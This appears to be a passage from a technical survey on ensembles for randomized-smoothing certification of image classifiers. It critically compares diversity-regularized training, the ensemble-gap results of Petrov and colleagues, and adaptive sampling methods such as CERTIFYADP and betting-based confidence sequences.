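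The geometric-median rule finds the probability vector with the smallest total distance to the members' vectors and returns its top class. One extreme member has less influence on this vector than on an average. With two classes, the vector is the ordinary median, so the rule gives the same answer as hard voting when the number of members is odd. But when Sadig and colleagues discuss the computation required, they describe the rule as averaging log-probabilities, which always picks the same class as logit averaging. It is unclear whether their results came from the geometric median or from averaging log-probabilities.

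The certificate comes from the standard theorem, with the ensemble as the base classifier. Sadig and colleagues write that they smooth each network individually, but their equations and algorithm combine the members' outputs on each noisy copy and count the ensemble's predictions. The certificate is valid if the weights are fixed and all members share the same noise draw, as they do in the algorithm. In a diagram, however, they describe the noise at inference as "asynchronous". If each of the five members received its own certification noise, the valid radius would be smaller by a factor of √5.

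They do not give the number of draws or the failure probability they used. Most of the figures fit the usual settings, with some images certified at 3.5σ and none at 4σ. However, CEAR with robust weighting on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 5% at radius 2.0, which is exactly 4σ. No method certifies anything at 4σ on MNIST, a much easier dataset, so the 5% is probably an error unless that run used different settings. In another row, for a single network on TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rises from 7% to 9% as the radius grows, which is impossible. The formula for certified accuracy also refers to the validation set that determines the weights. If they used the same images for both, the scores are slightly optimistic, though the individual certificates remain valid.

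Sadig and colleagues conclude that the geometric median is better at small radii and robust weighting at large ones. But in their CIFAR-10 results, which method is better seems to depend more on the training than on the radius. At every radius and noise level, the geometric median does at least as well as robust weighting for CEAR⁻, and the reverse is true for CEAR. This would make sense if training at different noise levels makes the members differ more in quality, so weighting them has more effect.

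The experiments don't isolate that effect, because they include no average with equal weights. For CEAR at σ = 1.0 and radius 1.0, robust weighting certifies 20% of CIFAR-10 images and majority voting 17%, but the two rules differ in their weights and in whether they use the members' confidence. The comparison with SWEEN is also weak. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, Sadig and colleagues certify 20% with their SWEEN baseline and 25% with their best variant, but Liu and colleagues had reported 27.7% for SWEEN-3.

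## Diversity between members and training for it

Neither averaging nor weighting can correct an error that all members make on the same noisy copy. The members of a seed ensemble differ because training is random. Other methods add a training loss term that directly rewards differences, and Yang and colleagues designed such a method for randomized smoothing.

### Different errors, scores and gradients

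Diversity has no agreed definition. As Pang, Xu and colleagues note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), most earlier work defined it through the members' errors. In randomized smoothing, members are diverse in this sense if they misclassify different noisy copies of an image. This kind of diversity affects the certificate most directly, but it doesn't always help. In the earlier majority-vote example, errors that always came in pairs lowered the success probability, while identical errors left it unchanged.

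Pang and colleagues instead defined diversity by the probabilities that members assign to the wrong classes. They take each member's probabilities for all classes except the true one, scale this vector to length 1, and compute the squared volume that the members' vectors span. With two members, this is 0 if both divide the leftover probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they put it on entirely different wrong classes. Members can be diverse in this sense while always agreeing on the top class. Averaging them still helps, because it spreads the leftover probability over several wrong classes.

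*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) adds a penalty, called GAL, for aligned input gradients to the members' average cross-entropy during training. A member's input gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises its training loss fastest. If the members' gradients point the same way, a perturbation that fools one member will probably fool the others.

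### Gradient similarity and ζ

Gradients also determine how strongly the members' margins vary together under noise. Take one image and one rival class, and suppose each member's margin is linear near the image. On a noisy copy, member j's margin is then m_j + g_j·ε, where m_j is its margin on the original image and g_j is the gradient of that margin. The ensemble's average margin changes by ḡ·ε, where ḡ is the average gradient. Each coordinate of the noise has variance σ², so

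Var(average margin) = σ²‖ḡ‖².

By the same calculation, the covariance between members i and j is σ²g_i·g_j. For locally linear members whose gradients all have the same length, dividing this covariance by one member's variance gives the noise correlation ζ_p, which equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Expanding ‖ḡ‖² then gives the variance formula of Horváth and colleagues, with this cosine in place of ζ.

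Their estimate of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. The cosine between two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so networks that differ only in their seed respond to noise very similarly. Horváth and colleagues nevertheless call such networks "sufficiently diverse", because combining them still reduces variance noticeably.

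The cosine between two members' gradients also determines how often their errors coincide. Suppose each member has a mean margin one standard deviation above zero, so each errs on 16% of the noisy copies. If the gradients are perpendicular, both members err on 2.5% of the copies. If the cosine is 0.82, both err on 10%, and when one member errs, the other also errs about 64% of the time.

Horváth and colleagues restrict ζ to values between 0 and 1, but the cosine between two gradients can be negative. If three gradients of equal length lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the cosine between any two is −0.5 and their average is zero. In the linear model, noise would then never change the ensemble's prediction. Real networks are not linear, so this is not a realistic target. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) bases a rating of gradient diversity on a similar linearity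 assumption, but the assumption needs to hold only for most inputs and small perturbations.

### The conditions of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues allow for curvature. They call a function β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so a linear function has β = 0. Let M be the ensemble's weighted average margin over a rival, measured in probabilities, and let G be the length of its weighted average gradient, with weights that add up to 1. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

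- Sufficient condition: if G ≤ M/r − βr for every rival, no perturbation within r changes the prediction.
- Necessary condition: if no perturbation within r changes the prediction, then G ≤ M/r + βr for every rival.

The proof uses a Taylor expansion. A step of length r in the worst direction lowers a linear margin by rG, and curvature can change the result by at most βr² in either direction. The smallest margin within r therefore lies between M − rG − βr² and M − rG + βr². If the lower bound is at least zero, the prediction is safe, and if the upper bound is negative, some perturbation changes the prediction.

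For linear members, the two conditions are identical, and both give the radius M/G already used for choosing weights. Yang and colleagues also prove that combining two robust members increases the guaranteed radius. For linear members with equal margins and an angle θ between their gradients, the radius increases by a factor of √(2/(1 + cos θ)), the same factor the variance formula gives for two members with ζ = cos θ.

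With curved members, the sufficient and necessary conditions differ by 2βr, and an ensemble that falls between them may or may not be robust. The abstract calls diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary conditions" for robustness, which is too strong even without this gap. The theorem limits the length of the average gradient, and members with short gradients can meet this limit even if all their gradients point the same way. Yang and colleagues prove the same pair of conditions for a single network, where diversity does not apply.

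Ordinary neural networks have no useful bound on β, but Yang and colleagues prove that probabilities averaged over Gaussian noise are β-smooth with β = 2/σ². They also construct a case in which β must be at least 0.24/σ², so their bound is at most about eight times the best possible one.

### Why the theorem does not explain the large radii

The margin M is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1. With β = 2/σ², the sufficient condition rG + 2r²/σ² ≤ M therefore cannot hold once r exceeds σ/√2, or about 0.71σ, even for an ensemble that gives the true class a probability of 1 on every noisy copy. At σ = 0.5 this limit is 0.35, but the largest gains of Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are at radii of 1.25 and above.

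The necessary condition stops being informative at an even smaller radius. The gradient of a smoothed margin has norm at most about 0.80/σ, so rG is smaller than 2r²/σ² whenever r is above 0.40σ. At those radii, every ensemble that predicts the right class satisfies the condition. When r is above 0.71σ, we can't use Theorem 1 to tell a robust ensemble from a fragile one.

A smaller β would extend this range, but not to a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5, which is 3σ. The largest curvature that a smoothed probability can have is 0.48/σ², about a quarter of the value that Yang and colleagues use. With β = 0.48/σ², the sufficient condition could hold up to 1.44σ, and the necessary condition could fail up to 1.65σ.

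The guarantee that two members beat one covers an even smaller range of radii. It holds only up to about 0.11σ if the members' smoothed gradients have a cosine of 0.82, and up to 0.29σ if the gradients are perpendicular. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions become coarse at large radii and point to their experiments instead.

What the theorem contributes is a training target. It identifies the gradient of the margin between the true class and a rival as the relevant one, rather than the gradient of the loss, and it shows that the average gradient should be short compared with the average margin. A standard result, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, supports the same target at any noise level:

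Var(average margin on x + ε) ≤ σ² × the mean of ‖gradient of the average margin at x + ε‖².

This holds for nonlinear networks too, so training that shortens the average gradient on noisy copies of an input also lowers an upper bound on the variance that makes the ensemble lose votes.

### Diversity-Regularized Training

Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT), the method of Yang and colleagues, adds two terms to the usual loss. Let m_i be the probability that member i gives the true class minus the probability it gives its own runner-up. For members i and j, the terms are

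- Gradient-diversity loss: L_GD = ‖∇m_i + ∇m_j‖
- Confidence-margin loss: L_CM = −(m_i + m_j)

The members train together to minimize

Σᵢ L_std(i) + ρ₁ Σ L_GD(i, j) + ρ₂ Σ L_CM(i, j).

L_std is the member's ordinary loss, either cross-entropy with Gaussian augmentation or the SmoothAdv loss. The coefficients ρ₁ and ρ₂ weight the two added terms. All terms use noisy copies of the training images. The last two sums include only valid pairs, in which both members classify the noisy copy correctly. If a member misclassifies a copy, only its ordinary loss applies to that member on that copy.

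The gradient-diversity loss falls when the members' gradients get shorter, as well as when the angle between them grows. Suppose two gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.82, so their sum has length 1.91. Turning them until they are 60 degrees apart reduces this to 1.73, but so does shortening both by 9% without changing the angle. Yang and colleagues intended the loss to combine the two effects. In their view, shortening gradients alone would hurt accuracy, and changing only the angle is hard because a cosine is bounded.

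The two members of a pair may also have different runner-up classes, in which case the loss adds gradients of margins over different classes. Theorem 1 contains no such sum for an averaging ensemble, but the loss does match the condition that Yang and colleagues prove for a max-margin ensemble of two members. They considered summing over all members at once instead of over pairs, but rejected this because all members would have to share a runner-up class, which is rare early in training.

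DRT starts from networks that have already had normal training. On CIFAR-10, each of the three ResNet-110 members first trained for 150 epochs (passes through the training set), and then all three trained together with DRT for another 150. A fair comparison would give the plain ensemble the same extra training, but Yang and colleagues do not describe such a control.

### Results with three members

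The best-known result is for CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, where DRT raised the certified accuracy of three averaged SmoothAdv networks from 24.2% to 30.3%. With Gaussian augmentation instead of SmoothAdv, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 24.9%. On MNIST, the largest gain was at radius 2.5, where accuracy rose from 12.9% to 29.0% with Gaussian augmentation.

As before, these figures are the best at each radius, but the choice now covers settings of ρ₁ and ρ₂ as well as noise levels, all compared on the test images. For Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues list 26 DRT ensembles but only three plain ones, so the selection favors DRT. It also hides the cost at small radii, because no single DRT ensemble reaches all the headline numbers. The table compares individual ensembles at σ = 0.5:

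| Three-member ensemble | ρ₁, ρ₂ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, plain | – | 69.4% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| Gaussian, weak DRT | 0.2, 2 | 69.7% | 50.8% | 30.8% | 15.9% |
| Gaussian, strong DRT | 10, 5 | 51.2% | 42.4% | 33.6% | 24.9% |
| SmoothAdv, plain | – | 61.1% | 48.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% |
| SmoothAdv, DRT | 1, 5 | 56.4% | 48.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% |

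Weak DRT improves the Gaussian ensemble at every radius, by only a few points. Strong DRT nearly doubles the ensemble's certified accuracy at radius 1.5 but loses 18 points at radius 0. The listed ACR for Gaussian augmentation at this noise level rises from 0.621 to 0.687, an 11% improvement over a plain ensemble. A single consistency-trained network of Horváth and colleagues had a higher ACR, 0.708.

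The SmoothAdv result also depends on which single network is the baseline. At radius 1.5 and the same σ, Horváth and colleagues' single SmoothAdv network certified 28.0% of their test images, compared with 21.9% for Yang and colleagues' single network. Horváth and colleagues' network was less accurate at radius 0 (52.6% against 60.6%), so different SmoothAdv settings can also trade accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones. The DRT ensemble still outperforms Horváth and colleagues' network by 2.3 points at radius 1.5 and 3.8 points at radius 0, though the two groups used different numbers of test images.

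On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues chose large values of ρ₁ and ρ₂ to favor large radii. With Gaussian augmentation, accuracy at radius 0 fell from 58.2% to 52.2%, while certified accuracy rose from 31.2% to 33.6% at radius 1.5 and from 14.4% to 18.4% at radius 3.0. With SmoothAdv, accuracy at radius 0 fell by 5.4 points, while certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose by 0.2 points, or one image out of 500. DRT therefore suits applications where large radii matter more than accuracy on unperturbed images.

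### Diverse members or better members

Both losses contribute on CIFAR-10. For Gaussian-trained networks at radius 1.5, the plain ensemble had a certified accuracy of 15.9%. The confidence-margin loss alone raised this to 17.2%, the gradient-diversity loss alone to 20.2%, and the two together to 24.9%. On MNIST at radius 2.5, the gradient-diversity loss alone gave the full gain, and the confidence-margin loss added less than a point.

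This test can't show whether the gain comes from diversity, because the gradient-diversity loss also shortens each member's own gradient. Testing one DRT member alone is more informative. Yang and colleagues did this and were surprised by how robust it was. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, along with the average gain from using three networks over the nine radii they report:

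| Training | One network | Three networks | Average gain over nine radii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 13.6% | 15.9% | 3.3 points |
| Gaussian with DRT | 24.2% | 24.9% | 1.0 points |
| SmoothAdv | 21.9% | 24.2% | 2.1 points |
| SmoothAdv with DRT | 28.6% | 30.3% | 1.5 points |

Most of DRT's improvement is in the individual networks. With Gaussian augmentation, a DRT ensemble scores 11.3 points higher than one plain network at radius 1.5, and a single DRT member scores 10.6 points higher. That single member also does far better than three plain networks. With SmoothAdv, the gains are 8.4 points for the ensemble and 6.7 for a single member.

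Combining the members helps less after DRT than before, whereas it should help more if DRT mainly made them respond differently to noise. This is what one would expect if the members mainly acquired shorter gradients and larger margins, both of which enlarge a single network's radius. It does not prove that the gradients stayed aligned, because networks with larger radii have less to gain from averaging, as with consistency training and SmoothAdv. A given increase in radius can also move fewer images past a threshold after DRT.

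Losses that target diversity more narrowly give little. Yang and colleagues trained ensembles with GAL, which penalizes the cosine between loss gradients but not their length, and with ADP, the method of Pang and colleagues. ADP rewards different scores for the wrong classes and adds a term for the entropy of the average prediction. All the ensembles in this comparison used Gaussian augmentation and equal weights on CIFAR-10:

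| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| ADP | 83.0% | 52.2% | 28.8% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| GAL | 82.2% | 53.6% | 27.6% | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |

ADP and GAL perform about as well as the plain ensemble up to radius 1.5 and slightly better at 2.0. On MNIST they gain about three points at radius 1.5, roughly half of DRT's gain. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results to these losses' lack of a theoretical guarantee. A simpler explanation is that changing the angle between gradients has a limited effect if the gradients stay large. GAL also uses loss gradients, which can point in a different direction from the margin gradient when there are more than two classes.

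A more decisive test would be to train three networks separately, each with a penalty on its own margin gradient and a reward for its own margin, and then combine them. If this ensemble matched DRT, comparing the members during training would be unnecessary. Measuring the lengths of the members' gradients and the cosines between them before and after DRT would also show which of the two changed.

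### Training cost and an alternative with dropout

The gradient-diversity loss contains a gradient, so minimizing it requires differentiating that gradient, which takes more computation than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, DRT with Gaussian augmentation took 3.82 seconds per batch of 256 images, compared with 6.39 for SmoothAdv, which runs a ten-step attack on each image. On MNIST, the times were 1.04 and 1.86 seconds, and combining DRT with SmoothAdv took 2.52. Yang and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but they compare DRT with SmoothAdv rather than with plain Gaussian training, and the DRT stage is run in addition to normal training. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the ensemble's size, although updating one member at a time would limit the computation in each step.

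*Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) avoids differentiating gradients. Its method, LPD, uses dropout, which switches off random units of a network during training. LPD groups the units in each network's last layer by how strongly they respond, finds the most common response levels across the ensemble, and assigns a different level to each member. Units close to their network's assigned level stay on with probability up to 0.98, and this falls to about 0.13 for other units. Each member therefore learns to rely on different features.

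Training three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 took 80 seconds per epoch with LPD, 54 with independent training and 64 with ADP. Two earlier methods that differentiate gradients took 703 and 4,106 seconds. Wu and colleagues did not time DRT.

Wu and colleagues' evidence for diverse gradients is doubtful. The median sum of the three pairwise cosines fell from 0.6 for independently trained networks to about 10⁻¹¹ with LPD. Random directions would give cosines of about 0.02 in size, so values this close to zero probably come from rounding. The gradients had almost vanished, with a median total length of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. A loss gradient becomes tiny whenever a network is extremely confident, even if its decision boundary is close. Tiny gradients can also make gradient-based attacks fail, so the high accuracies reported under attack may overstate the robustness.

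The tests of LPD's certified robustness used CROWN, which computes deterministic bounds through the layers of a network, rather than randomized smoothing. Because CROWN needs so much memory, the tests used much narrower networks and 200 correctly classified images. Each color value could change by at most 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eighth of one step in an 8-bit image. LPD certified far more of these images than independent training did, but this is little evidence of how it would affect certificates under Gaussian noise.

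Other recent work also mostly measures robustness against attacks. *LOTOS* (2024) proposes making the layers of different members orthogonal. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews this line of work and reports that a method based on boosting margins did not beat earlier diversity training. It also describes newer methods that train against attacks on publicly available models or use faster but weaker attacks. For randomized smoothing, the CEAR ensembles of Sadig and colleagues (2026) vary the members' training labels and noise levels instead of penalizing similar gradients.

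### When an ensemble is less robust than its members

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about ensembles in general. They study the prediction gap, the top class's probability minus the runner-up's. Smoothing all members with the same noise puts the same limit on how fast their probabilities can change, so in their framework the gap alone determines the certificate. They prove four main results about averages of such members:

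- If all members agree on the top class and the runner-up, the ensemble's gap is the weighted mean of theirs. It can never exceed the best member's.
- If they agree on the top class but have different runners-up, the ensemble's gap can exceed every member's. The possible gain shrinks as the members improve. With ten classes and a best gap of 0.5, the ensemble can reach at most 0.72, and with a best gap of 0.9, at most 0.94.
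- If they disagree on the top class, some choice of weights reduces the gap to zero, however robust each member is.
- If they agree on the top class, the ensemble is never less robust than its weakest member.

The best case is therefore when members agree on the top class and disagree on the runner-up, which is the diversity that ADP rewards. However, an ensemble whose members always agree on the top class is no more accurate than any one of them.

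Petrov and colleagues tested this on networks that Horváth and colleagues had released. With six ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's gap did not exceed the best member's on any of 1,000 images at any of three noise levels. It was smaller than every member's on 3% to 4% of the images. With three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, the ensemble's gap exceeded the best member's on 1.4% of 500 images and was smaller than every member's on 10.2%. On one CIFAR-10 image, the members were split between "horse" and "deer", and their gaps averaged 0.19 while the ensemble's was 0.007. Petrov and colleagues suggest that such a low gap may be appropriate, since people would also find the image confusing.

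On average, the ensembles had slightly smaller gaps than a single member, for example 0.73 against 0.76 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a user who cares about robustness is better off with a single network. But Horváth and colleagues measured a 15% higher ACR for ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks at the same noise level.

The results differ because, as Petrov and colleagues point out, they smooth each member first and average afterwards. The convexity argument given earlier shows that this order cannot give a higher ACR than the best member's, at least with one-sided radii. The gap also counts confidence in a wrong class as robustness, whereas the ACR counts it as zero. Their experiment is good evidence against averaging after smoothing, but it does not test the ensembles that Horváth and colleagues certify.

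Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with another way of combining members after smoothing, in which the ensemble returns the prediction of the most confident smoothed member. If all members are right, the guaranteed radius is halfway between their largest and smallest radii. For example, radii of 1.5σ and 0.5σ give a guarantee of 1.0σ. If the second member has the same radius but is wrong, the guarantee falls to 0.5σ.

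Combining the members before smoothing removes the limit on the gain and the protection that agreement provides. With two classes, the bound of Petrov and colleagues allows no gain, but the majority vote in the earlier example gained when the errors were independent. The vote lost when the errors came in pairs, even though all three smoothed members predicted the true class.

For locally linear members with two classes, averaging the margins restores that protection. The average gradient is never longer than the mean of the members' gradient lengths, so if every member favors the true class, the ratio M/G is at least as large as the weakest member's. Such an ensemble can therefore do worse than all its members only where they respond nonlinearly to noise, which is more likely at high noise levels.

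## Adaptive sampling and early stopping

An ensemble of ten needs a million network runs to certify one image, but it can reduce this number by taking fewer draws, running fewer members on each draw, or both. For most images, far fewer draws are enough to determine whether the image is robust at a given radius, and on most draws a few members are enough to decide the vote.

### Testing one radius in stages

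CERTIFY looks for the largest radius it can prove. Horváth and colleagues designed an adaptive version, CERTIFYADP, for an easier question: is the smoothed classifier robust at a radius r that the user fixed in advance? By the one-sided formula, it is if the success probability p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). The algorithm has five steps:

1. Guess the winning class from 100 draws, as CERTIFY does.
2. Take n₁ fresh draws and count how many return the guessed class.
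3. If a lower bound on p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), return the class as certified at r.
4. If an upper bound on p_A is below Φ(r/σ), give up and abstain.
5. Otherwise discard the count and repeat steps 2 to 4 with a larger number of fresh draws. Abstain if the last of the s stages is also inconclusive.

Each stage adds another chance of issuing a false certificate, so the Bonferroni correction allows each of the s lower bounds to fail with probability at most α/s. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most α. A second parameter, β, limits the chance of giving up too soon. The algorithm divides β among only the first s − 1 stages, since giving up at the last stage is the same as abstaining.

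Horváth and colleagues prove three guarantees:

- The probability of returning a false certificate is at most α, as with CERTIFY.
- If p_A is high enough for radius r, the probability of giving up before the last stage is at most β.
- If the last stage is large enough, CERTIFYADP can certify radii as large as CERTIFY can with n draws.

The required size of the last stage, n_s, follows from the case in which all draws agree. CERTIFY's lower bound is then α^(1/n), and the last stage's is (α/s)^(1/n_s). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

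n_s = n(1 + ln s / ln(1/α)).

With n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and four stages, this is 100,000 × (1 + 1.386/6.908), or about 120,000.

This guarantee covers only the largest possible radius. When some draws disagree, the last stage is slightly weaker than CERTIFY. Its lower bound lies about 3.48 standard errors below the observed share, compared with 3.09 for CERTIFY, and using 20% more draws does not fully offset the difference. Matching CERTIFY in such cases would take about 127,000 draws.

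### An example with four stages

Take stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws, with α and β both 0.001. At a target radius of r = σ, the success probability must be at least 0.841. The table shows the share of draws that settles the question at each stage, along with the largest radius that the stage could certify if all its draws agreed:

| Draws in the stage | Largest possible radius | Certify r = σ if the share is at least | Give up on r = σ if the share is at most |
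| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.41σ | 96% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 2.40σ | 88% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 3.15σ | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| 120,000 | 3.81σ | 84.5% | – |

If all of the first 100 draws agree, the lower bound is 0.00025^(1/100), or 0.920, which is well above 0.841. Even 96 successes are enough. The photograph of the ship, with a success probability of 0.90 at σ = 0.5, usually takes two stages to certify at radius 0.5. It passes the first stage only about 2% of the time and the second about 98%. Certification usually takes 1,200 draws, including the 100 for the guess, instead of 100,100.

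At r = 3σ, the success probability must be at least 0.9987. Even 1,000 draws that all agree give a lower bound of only 0.992, so no image can be certified before the 10,000-draw stage, which allows at most two errors. Sampling can still stop early, because four errors in the first 100 draws rule out this radius, although the same result is enough to certify the image at r = σ.

When CERTIFYADP succeeds, it shows only that the radius is at least r, and when it abstains, the radius remains unknown, so its results cannot be used to compute an ACR. The algorithm could soundly report a larger radius when it succeeds, because all four lower bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. But an image for which sampling stopped after 100 draws would get a radius of at most 1.41σ, however robust it is.

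### Measured savings in noise draws

Horváth and colleagues tested these four stages on consistency-trained networks. The last column shows how many times fewer draws CERTIFYADP needed than CERTIFY:

| Base classifier | Target radius | Images reaching the last stage | Reduction in draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 (1σ) | 1.8% | 34 |
| One ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 (3σ) | 10.0% | 5 |
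| Ten ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 (1σ) | 0.6% | 67 |
| Ten ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 (3σ) | 8.6% | 6 |
| Three ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.50 (2σ) | 0.8% | 43 |
| Three ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.50 (3.5σ) | 24.0% | 3 |

Certified accuracy differed from CERTIFY's by at most two images out of 500. The savings are smallest in the bottom row because only the last stage can certify a radius of 3.5σ, so every image that qualifies for a certificate must go through all four stages.

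A few difficult images account for most of the draws. An image that reaches the last stage requires 131,200 draws, more than with CERTIFY. For the ten-network ensemble at radius 0.75, the 8.6% of images that reached it used 64% of all draws. The 67-fold reduction at radius 0.25 comes from a run in which three of 500 images reached the last stage; in another run, four did, and the reduction was 55-fold. The largest reduction factors are therefore imprecise, although the savings are clearly large.

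Each stage should use roughly ten times as many draws as the one before. For a single Gaussian-trained network at r = σ, two stages of 1,000 and 110,000 draws gave a 10-fold reduction, and the four stages above gave a 20-fold reduction. Four evenly spaced stages, from 30,000 to 120,000 draws, gave only a 3-fold reduction, because even the easiest image had to use 30,000 draws.

Testing several radii separately can still take fewer samples than one run of CERTIFY. For the ten-network ensemble, the tests at radii 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 together used about a quarter as many samples as CERTIFY. CERTIFY is the better choice for a full curve of certified accuracy, since one run gives a radius for every image.

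### Why a good count is not a reason to stop

Stopping CERTIFY as soon as the lower bound is high enough is invalid, because the Clopper-Pearson bound limits the chance of error only for a number of draws chosen in advance.

Suppose the base classifier returns the guessed class on exactly half of the noisy copies, so that no certificate is justified. Ten draws all return that class with probability 1/1,024, so a single test with ten draws keeps the chance of a false certificate below the 0.1% limit. But someone who keeps taking new batches of ten until one is unanimous has about a 1% chance of a false certificate within ten batches, and a 62% chance within 1,000.

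Pooling all the draws delays false certificates but does not prevent them. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running count eventually strays from its expected value by more than any fixed number of standard deviations. If p_A is exactly at the threshold, someone who checks after every draw and keeps sampling indefinitely will eventually see a count that appears to justify a certificate.

When 100,000 draws turn out to be too few, the first test has already used the whole failure probability α, leaving none for a second test, as Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. CERTIFYADP avoids this by fixing the number of tests in advance and dividing α among them.

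### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval for p_A after every draw, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain p_A. The user can therefore stop sampling at any time and for any reason. Voráček gives two ways to construct a confidence sequence.

The union-bound method extends the Bonferroni correction to an unlimited number of checks. It computes a new interval each time the number of draws doubles and allows the k-th interval a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities sum to α over all k. Unlike CERTIFYADP, this method counts all earlier draws at each check. CERTIFYADP could do the same, because the Bonferroni correction does not require fresh draws.

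The betting method tests every candidate value p for the success probability with an imaginary game. A player starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each draw, splits all their current wealth between a bet on success and a bet on failure. A success multiplies the stake on success by 1/p, and a failure multiplies the stake on failure by 1/(1 − p); the other stake is lost. If p is the true success probability, the game is fair and the player's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The method can therefore reject p as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001.

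After H successes in t draws, the player stakes the fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) on success. This fraction is close to the observed success rate but never 0 or 1, so a single draw cannot bankrupt the player. The stakes do not depend on p, and a computer can find all the rejected values of p without simulating each game.

If every draw agrees, the betting method certifies r = σ after 55 draws and r = 3σ after about 8,900. CERTIFYADP needs 100 and 11,100 draws for the same radii, not counting those used for the guess. A test with a fixed number of draws would need only 40 and about 5,100, but it would fail if a single draw disagreed.

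Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, using a different residual network, WideResNet-40, and training it twice. The table gives the average number of draws needed to decide whether an image is robust at the target radius:

| Network | Target radius | CERTIFYADP | Union bound | Betting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
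| First | 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained | 2.0 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting needed fewer draws than CERTIFYADP in all six cases, by factors of 1.2 to 3.7. The variation between the two networks shows how much the savings depend on the number of images near the threshold. Both methods use a small fraction of CERTIFY's 100,000 draws, so most of the saving over CERTIFY comes from fixing the radius in advance.

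CERTIFYADP's bound on false certificates is proved, so Voráček's description of the method as "only a heuristics" is fair only for the choice of stages and the even division of α. A confidence sequence can continue sampling on the hardest inputs, where CERTIFYADP always abstains. In practice it also needs a limit, because sampling could otherwise continue forever on an image whose p_A is exactly at the threshold.

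### Choosing the number of draws for each input

Confidence sequences can also produce a radius instead of a yes-or-no answer. The user stops when the interval is narrow enough and computes the radius from its lower end. To reach a width of 0.02 in Voráček's test, betting took 47,215 draws on average and the staged method took 94,900. When the success probability is high, a fixed width in probability is a poor target because small differences in probability then change the radius most. Stopping when the corresponding interval for the radius is narrow enough would be equally valid and more useful.

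Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number of draws before the main test. They roughly estimate p_A from a small sample, then pick a sample size that should keep the loss of radius below a set limit. On ImageNet, this made certification more than four times as fast and reduced the certified radius by 0.10. Voráček notes that the limit on the loss is only approximate, because the rough estimate may be inaccurate. The certificate is valid as long as the final bound uses only fresh draws, since the sample size is then fixed before they are taken.

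### How the radius shrinks with fewer draws

The simplest saving is to use fewer draws for every image and accept smaller radii. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, report that 10 to 100 times fewer draws commonly reduce the radius by only about 20%. They approximate the expected radius with n draws as

R(n) ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)),

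where z is about 3.3 for α = 0.001. The square root is the standard error of the observed share, so 100 times fewer draws make the margin of error ten times as large.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives a simpler rule for the average radius over a dataset. If nearly all images have a success probability of at least 0.7, the average radius with n draws is about 1 − 1.64z/√n of what unlimited draws would give. This is 98% for 100,000 draws, 95% for 10,000 and 83% for 1,000.

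They add that the same ratios hold for individual images, but exact Clopper-Pearson bounds contradict this. The table gives the radius when the observed share equals the true success probability:

| Success probability | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.13σ | 0.21σ | 0.24σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.90 | 1.11σ | 1.23σ | 1.26σ | 1.28σ |
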